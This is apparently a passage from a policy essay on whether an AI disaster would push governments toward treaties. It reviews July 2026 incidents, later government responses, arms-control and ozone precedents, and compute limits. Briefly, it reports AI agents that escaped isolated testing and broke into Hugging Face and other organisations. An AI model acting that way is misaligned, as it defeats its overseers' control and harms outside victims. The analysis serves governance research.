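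Sputnik was a rival's success, not an accident, so its closest AI parallels would be a disaster in which one country's AI harms another, or a sudden display of foreign ability. In January 2025 the American investor Marc Andreessen called the release of a cheap and capable Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, "AI's Sputnik moment". But an accident at home could have a similar effect, because an AI system that can disable a power grid by mistake could presumably be used to do so deliberately. Governments would learn both that AI is dangerous and that it is a powerful weapon.

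A calculation with invented numbers shows how a government could become more afraid of AI and still race harder. Suppose it values a lead in AI at 10 units and a catastrophe at minus 100, and thinks that racing carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 units. After a disaster, it raises its estimate of the chance to 8 per cent, but it also values a lead at 20, because AI now seems more powerful. Racing is now worth 20 − 8 = 12. The estimated chance would have to rise above 15 per cent to make racing less attractive than before the disaster, and above 20 per cent to make stopping the better choice.

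A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly told forum users who asked about warning shots that a shock might convince everyone that AI is hugely important and that they should invest far more in it. The researcher also feared that frightened officials would regulate the most careful developers and leave reckless ones alone, or take over AI development and do it worse. On this view, a disaster makes people more afraid but does not help them understand the problem better, and rules written in a panic are hard to undo.

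The researcher gave rough odds for an imagined disaster in 2023, about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as deadly. The odds were 85 per cent that it would make no major difference, 12 per cent that it would make the situation a lot worse and 3 per cent that it would make it a lot better. Harm looks four times as likely as help. But the example also assumed that humanity had only a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome without the disaster. The disaster could lower that chance by at most one percentage point, so the expected loss is at most 0.12 points. If "a lot better" means raising the chance above 5 per cent, the expected gain is larger than the loss. Someone this pessimistic has less reason to fear a shock than the odds suggest, while someone who thinks the world is on a fairly good course has more. The researcher called all of these numbers very unreliable.

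### The incidents of July 2026

Until 2026 this was all speculation. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the case, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody died in these incidents, which were warning shots in the terms of this debate. They involved a limited loss of control, because the agents attacked real organisations when they should have stayed inside a test.

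Many people in the industry read them that way. Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, reported that the journalist Stephen Witt wrote in The New York Times that "AI has gone rogue" and called for a global pause in AI research. Witt found wide support among insiders for an open letter. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to lead in creating an international regulator to slow AI development.

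Companies acted first. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pauses partly fit Branwen's picture of patching, since each company stopped to improve its safeguards and would decide for itself when to continue. But stopping work on a company's best product is a more serious step than fixing a bug. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

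Governments and companies then took a series of steps, and few of them bind anybody.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some of their training | Nobody; each company decides when to resume |
| By 11 September | Open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Nobody |
| September | Bills in the US Congress and the British parliament to ban superintelligence | Nobody unless they pass |
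| 25 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nobody; a political promise |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Nobody; the company decides when to resume |
| 29 September | White House accord with six technology companies | Nobody; voluntary |
| 15 November | The United States and nine partners sign a declaration on AI supply chains | Nobody; a declaration |
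| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions by AI | Nobody; unwritten |
| 19 November | US controls on advanced chips enter into force | Suppliers of advanced chips and their customers |
| November | UN conference on autonomous weapons agrees to two more years of talks | Nobody |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence; Britain proposes an international accord | Nobody; proposals |

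Under the accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No court can enforce the accord. Trump had rejected the slowdown that Amodei asked for earlier that month. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an Italian opinion piece, describes Amodei's proposal for an understanding with China modelled on the first US–Soviet missile limits, with a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

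### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important government response was the joint one by two rivals, the United States and China. The White House and China's State Council published nearly identical accounts of it after Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes them side by side. The countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or "SI", and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

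Neither account specified when a government would have to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to require its use or what each side would tell the other. The 1986 notification convention has a similar weakness, but states had at least written down what they owed one another. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit mattered mainly because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

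By mid-November the channel was still not working, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to a Reuters report that VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) summarises. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said before the next meeting that the two sides would work out ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems.

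Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The two statements are similar, but because the understanding is unwritten, neither side has a text to hold the other to.

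In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he then told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

### New chip controls in the same week

The only binding step in the table was a US rule against China. The Commerce Department filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same computing power from data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of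 computing power to a company headquartered in China. The threshold, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives in the department's own unit, is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exemption for American companies.

Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* traces this rule to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, so it would be wrong to count the rule as a response to the July incidents. Megaspeed says it complied with the law. But the rule shows how quickly a government can act when it wants to gain an advantage over a rival. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi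 embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Bessent also combined blame with a call to race. He said that any AI-based attack "that you see" comes from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, Frudd reports. But an American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that he saw no conflict between the military understanding and the competition. He has a point, since the United States and the Soviet Union also built weapons while they maintained a hotline. A government that holds this view, however, will accept only agreements that do not restrict the race.

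The United States also found it easier to agree with friendly countries. In the declaration of 15 November, it joined Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in promising to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. A future disaster could likewise push each power to cooperate more closely with its own allies, which would not make a treaty between the powers any easier.

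### The talks on autonomous weapons

In November, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They met under a 1980 treaty on especially inhumane weapons, whose members had been discussing the subject since 2014. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year, and nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt them quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were opposed. Since every member has to agree, the conference settled for two more years of work on proposals that might not be binding, Mother Jones reported.

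These talks began long before July, so they are not direct evidence of the incidents' effect. But they do weaken the idea that a lack of deaths is what has prevented an agreement. A UN report cited by Mother Jones found that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, and some of those drones were semi-autonomous. The countries that make and use such weapons gain from them, and the victims mostly live elsewhere. An accident that made the governments of the leading AI powers fear for their own safety could have a different effect.

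The nearly 100 countries could go ahead without the others. After the same forum failed to ban landmines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside it within about a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The landmine treaty has still saved lives, but a treaty without the leading AI powers could not restrain the companies that build the most advanced models.

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation, sees more movement on AI safety than on weapons. She said on the podcast Global Dispatches that during those negotiations some developing countries suspected rich ones of using "safety" as an excuse to deny them access to AI. She now sees a growing consensus that governments need to discuss safety and manage the risks. If she is right, more governments would be willing to treat a future disaster as a sign of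 wider danger than a few years ago.

### Proposals at the end of November

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models before passing a first threshold, measured partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits could change as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. The proposal goes beyond patching, because OpenAI accepts that people might be unable to control even a well-behaved system if it is too far ahead of them. However, it depends on rivals making the same commitment, and OpenAI would benefit if common rules slowed its competitors too.

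The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that the world was approaching a turning point in AI. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and he wants to use that position to negotiate an accord named after Manchester. Developers would have to disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would evaluate models, and people would have to be able to intervene when a system strays from its goals, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Britain does not propose to stop AI development. Its AI Security Institute plans to publish draft safety standards for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

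### Two ways to read the record

Supporters of the Chernobyl hope can point to the speed of the response. The United States and China announced their channel about ten weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The hotline started working ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and on the same timetable the new channel would start working in May 2027. If incidents that killed nobody could get rivals to negotiate this quickly, a real disaster might lead them to agree to much more.

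Critics can answer that nearly five months of incidents, letters and summits had produced no binding agreement on AI, and that the only binding measure was one rival's restriction on the other. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published two days before the channel was announced, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urges governments to ban superintelligence "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater expected governments to do nothing "until the AI starts killing people" (quoted in Common Dreams).

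The first reading also overstates the incidents' role. American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends this idea, and the September summit might well have produced some statement on AI even without the break-in. The incidents probably made the subject more urgent, but nobody can say how much they contributed to the creation of the channel.

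The absence of a treaty is weak evidence about which side is right, because neither expected one from harmless incidents. If supporters would have put the chance of a treaty after such incidents at 5 per cent and critics at 1 per cent, someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the supporters' view a 49 per cent chance of being right. The incidents also lacked features that make agreement more likely, such as serious harm in several countries.

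We also can't predict from these events how governments would respond to a disaster like Chernobyl. Deaths would make it much harder for officials to call the event a bug, and would probably bring more governments to the talks, but they would also increase the pressure to find a culprit. If the victims lived in one country and the AI system came from another, the deaths could give governments a reason to blame each other and build AI faster.

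## Whether an agreement can still work once the technology has spread

Even if a disaster pushed governments to negotiate instead of racing, AI might by then have spread too far for them to control. The spread of software is especially hard to reverse. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model's weights (its trained parameters), the developer cannot take them back.

Governments have reached treaties on nuclear weapons, poison gas and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after these technologies had spread, with very different results.

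### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons came early, when only the United States had them. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb, and would license and inspect other nuclear work. States that cheated would be punished, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent this. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

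The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones, and discuss controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their monopoly, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

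The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed when only the United States had nuclear weapons, so its failure can't be explained by coming too late. The more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded after five countries had them. The United States and China could have the same dispute over AI that the United States and the Soviet Union had over the Baruch Plan, because whichever is behind has reason to refuse a freeze that would keep it there.

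Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised the five states that had exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear powers, and every other member promised not to acquire one. In return, the other members could use civil nuclear technology under IAEA inspection, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

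Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, four more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before its first nuclear test. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, so nine is a fairly good result, though American promises to defend allies probably contributed too. The treaty did much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. The world's stockpile grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

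### Chemical weapons

Gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War before governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol of 1925. States that joined promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but they could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The protocol did not provide for inspections. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, probably as much because they feared retaliation as because of the protocol.

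The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and storing the weapons, and required members to declare and destroy their stocks. Members declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest stock at about 40,000 tonnes, finished destroying it in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared total in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Members also declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have seen most of them destroyed, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows from the convention.

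Some members have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, but investigators blamed its forces for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack at Douma in 2018. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's right to vote. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

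The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly eliminated the large stockpiles of its members, which is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has done. But it could not remove the means of making gas. Chlorine, for example, is an industrial chemical that no government could abolish. In 1995 a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, made its own sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

### The ozone layer

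In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, stable and already in refrigerators, spray cans and foam around the world. By the mid-1980s factories were making about a million tonnes a year.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. Treaty talks were already under way when British scientists reported in May 1985 that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned by more than a third in spring. The models of the time had not predicted this hole. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

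DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but mostly stopped around 1980, when new rules seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. The substitutes were not quite ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and the prospect of a treaty helped bring them to market.

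The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out by barring members from trading the chemicals with them. From 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries helped poorer ones convert their factories. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every country has joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

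The Montreal Protocol worked even though nobody could collect the CFCs already in the air, some of which last for a century. The damage depends on the total amount in the air, so cutting new emissions still helped, though scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only in about the 2060s. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

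### What made late control possible

Four conditions helped governments control these technologies after they had spread: only a few producers made the product, outsiders could detect it, users had substitutes, and countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade. The table uses these conditions to compare the technologies with released AI models and the chips that developers use to train new ones. The grades are rough judgements.

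| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Released AI models | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Partly | Yes | No, since anyone can copy them | Yes |
| Bulky or detectable | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, in large numbers |
| Substitutes | Partly | Yes, other weapons | Yes, within a few years | Partly | Partly |
| Trade penalties | Yes | Yes, for some chemicals | Yes | Hard to apply | Yes |

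*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that the popular comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces that inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. AI is essentially software with many uses, so Afina and Lewis think it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source AI spreads.

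Afina and Lewis are right about released models. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem even for unreleased models. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many versions as it runs, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove it to a rival.

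No one can recall the recipe for sarin or an AI model once it has spread. But someone with the recipe still needs chemicals, equipment and skill to make the gas, while someone who downloads a model already has the finished product and needs only a computer that can run it.

Afina and Lewis's argument is weaker for systems that do not yet exist. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful can run the finished model. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, using machines and memory from a few suppliers. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, think intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

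Controlling chip-making by treaty is diplomatically difficult because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in Taiwan's nuclear plants, which the IAEA inspects under an arrangement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and judges whether each could be undone. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

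- continued progress in training methods
- new approaches that need far less computing
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the public release or theft of such a model
- the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help

Barnett calls four reversible: the political influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, weak enforcement, and tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips. These are one researcher's ratings, but they sharpen the objection about lateness. A disaster could quickly change the politics and make governments accept inspectors they had refused the month before, but it could not undo any of the five developments that he thinks are nearly irreversible.

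He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so governments may recognise one only after passing it. This makes the risk of waiting for a disaster hard to limit, because no measurement shows how much longer it is safe to wait.

### How quickly AI abilities spread

The best evidence on how fast the technology spreads is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on hacking tasks. It performed about as well as closed models from four or seven months earlier, depending on the type of task. For earlier open models the gap had been six to ten months. The table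 adds older and later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

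These figures may make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on material similar to public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A cautious range for the gap is therefore about four months to a year.

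To keep an ability out of public hands, a treaty would have to take effect before open models catch up with closed ones. If a newly released closed model caused a disaster through its skill at hacking, anyone could download a comparable model four to seven months later, on AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates. Even the treaties after Chernobyl took five months to adopt, and most have taken years. Only an emergency order against releasing such models could take effect in time, and it would have to cover China, whose companies made most of the strongest open models. The United States has not solved this problem at home either. A voluntary White House framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of closed models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

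A downloaded model is also harder to police than a closed one. A company can refuse requests to a model it runs and close suspicious accounts, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. If that continues, the capability that caused a disaster would spread from a few companies to thousands of organisations within months, and to home computers in about a year.

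The spread of the technology can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But defenders are not always quick enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

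### What falling compute needs do to a treaty

Because training still needs many chips, most draft AI treaties limit how much computation, or compute, developers may use to train a model. Drafters count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Andrea Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of the first drafts, proposed banning the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and regulating those above 10^21. Two years later, Scher and colleagues also proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 in advance, and owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000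 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

The main difference between the drafts reflects how far AI models had spread in the meantime. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them could be downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people using these models, so they would forbid anyone to retrain an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP, since large modifications take enough computing for inspectors to notice.

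A fixed limit on training compute weakens faster when training methods improve faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A tenfold fall would take about 2.1 years at threefold a year, 1.3 years at sixfold and seven months at sixtyfold.

The next table shows how this affects the MIRI draft. It starts with a model that needs 10^24 FLOP to train on the day the limits are set, and shows how long 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would take to train an equally capable model in later years. The times assume, as the draft does, that such a cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

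| Years after the limits are set | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 7.7 × 10^20 | 14 hours |

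At first, training such a model secretly on a small cluster would be too slow to be worthwhile. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, training would take little more than a week after four years. Soon afterwards the compute needed would fall below 10^22, and nobody would have to report the training. At a sixfold yearly fall, it would reach that point after about two and a half years. Limits based on the methods of 2026 would therefore be far too loose by the time a slow treaty took effect. Governments took 28 months to agree on the Montreal Protocol, and in that time the compute needed would fall about 13-fold at the lower rate and 65-fold at the higher one.

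Drafters have two main answers. Miotti's treaty would make members meet at least once a year to review the limits. But each time they lowered the limits, the treaty would cover more ordinary computers, eventually including those people have at home. Scher and colleagues would also try to stop the improvement itself, by banning research that makes general AI more capable and allowing larger training runs to use only approved methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

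The table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that progress would continue at past rates under the treaty. Researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, so a ban on large training runs would probably slow them even without a ban on research. But the table also leaves out ways to improve models with little or no training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several. Developers can let a finished model work longer on each problem, train a small model on the output of a larger one, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute.

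Adapting an existing model is a particular problem for the MIRI draft. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Adapting it with 1 per cent of that compute would take 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the level at which the draft bans retraining. Such work would still need approval, but someone who ignored the rule could finish it on 16 unmonitored chips in about five weeks. The limit would stop a thorough rebuilding of the model but not an ordinary adaptation, which may be all that a criminal needs.

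Governments would also have to agree where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give numbers, and the thresholds at which their training bans begin range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of progress.

### Whether a late treaty could still hold back the frontier

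Supporters of the hope can accept all this and reply that a late treaty could work without recalling existing models. The Montreal Protocol phased out the production of CFCs but left the old ones in the air. Governments could likewise leave today's models in circulation and stop companies from training much stronger ones. The worst dangers in this debate come from systems that nobody has built yet, so limiting new models might be enough.

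Arms control offers some support for the idea that an agreement could still work, since treaties have set limits below what states already had, as Scher and colleagues note. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Governments could likewise close or convert data centres, although inspectors cannot watch the deletion of every copy of a model the way they can watch workers cut up a ship.

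A treaty that limits frontier AI development also has to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than the original lag because 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Those 12 months give the leader time to discover a secret project and respond.

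But the model assumes that the stock of computing doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so a secret project could move faster the longer the pause lasts. After two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. With less warning time, the countries must monitor each other more closely, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, and if it costs twice as much, the pause cannot work at all.

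Diffusion makes the problem worse. If the follower starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers, which Gan calls an illustration, depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. The more useful result is that a pause becomes easier to break as chips accumulate. Governments that wanted a lasting pause would therefore probably need to limit the number of new chips as well as how companies use them.

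An agreement would also need a rule for states that leave. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a reactor and the means to extract plutonium, and tested a bomb less than four years later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during a 12-month notice period. A government determined to build a powerful system would have a strong reason to refuse, so the rule would depend on whether other states were willing to enforce it.

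The reply also assumes that no model already public is dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do great harm itself, substantially help to build one that does, or be modified to do either. Once such a model is public, stopping new training would not be enough, and governments would have to police every computer able to run it. He thinks this could be effectively impossible. If the best open models in 2027 or 2028 can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty on large training runs would come too late, even if every operator of a large data centre obeyed it.

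A copied model lasts as long as anyone keeps it, unlike CFCs, which slowly break down in the air. Older models may still become less dangerous in some fields, though not in others. A model that finds flaws in software loses some of its value to criminals once programmers have repaired the flaws it can find. A model that can help someone make a pathogen stays dangerous until there are vaccines, screening or other defences, which could take much longer.

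Whether a late treaty would work therefore depends largely on what caused the disaster. If a company's most advanced system escaped the company's control, limits on training would address the danger fairly directly, provided that nobody had released or stolen a comparable model. If a criminal used an open-weight model, those limits would not stop another criminal from using the same model. Misuse is also the more likely cause of a first, survivable disaster, so a late treaty may be unable to prevent a repeat of the most likely kind of "AI Chernobyl".

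## The ethics of waiting for a disaster

An agreement that followed an "AI Chernobyl" would come only after people had died. Some critics therefore object to the hope on moral grounds, however likely it is to come true. But people can hold at least five attitudes towards such a disaster, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

| Attitude | Example | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a disaster | An adviser tells a minister that governments will probably act only after many deaths | The forecast may be wrong, or may discourage people from trying |
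| Hoping for one | A founder would be disappointed if AI never caused a serious accident | He wishes harm on strangers |
| Planning to use one | A diplomat drafts a treaty to put forward after an accident | She may exploit the victims, or distort the cause to fit her plan |
| Declining to prevent one | A researcher keeps a repair secret so that a dangerous fault will become public | She lets people die whom she could have saved |
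| Causing one | An activist sabotages a system to frighten governments | He kills people |

An adviser who says that governments rarely act before people die may be right, and keeping quiet would not save anyone. The prediction becomes a problem when someone treats it as a reason to stop pushing for earlier action, or when the person making it could prevent the disaster but does not.

Finkel hopes that if a disaster has to come, it will be of a useful size. This conditional hope is like hoping that an unavoidable earthquake strikes at night, when the schools are empty. Preferring a disaster to no disaster is much worse, because it means wishing death on strangers. The remark by Russell's unnamed executive could express either attitude. One test of which attitude someone holds is how they would feel if governments signed a good treaty next month and the disaster never came.

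People can plan to use a disaster without hoping for one, as hospitals prepare for train crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against praying for a minor catastrophe, but they also write on the If Anyone Builds It website that clearer warning signs would help much more if humanity started preparing now. The campaigner who imagined the hospital deaths calls hoping for a disaster callous, since the campaign exists to prevent one, but still wants to teach the public in advance how to recognise one.

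### Trading a small disaster for a larger one

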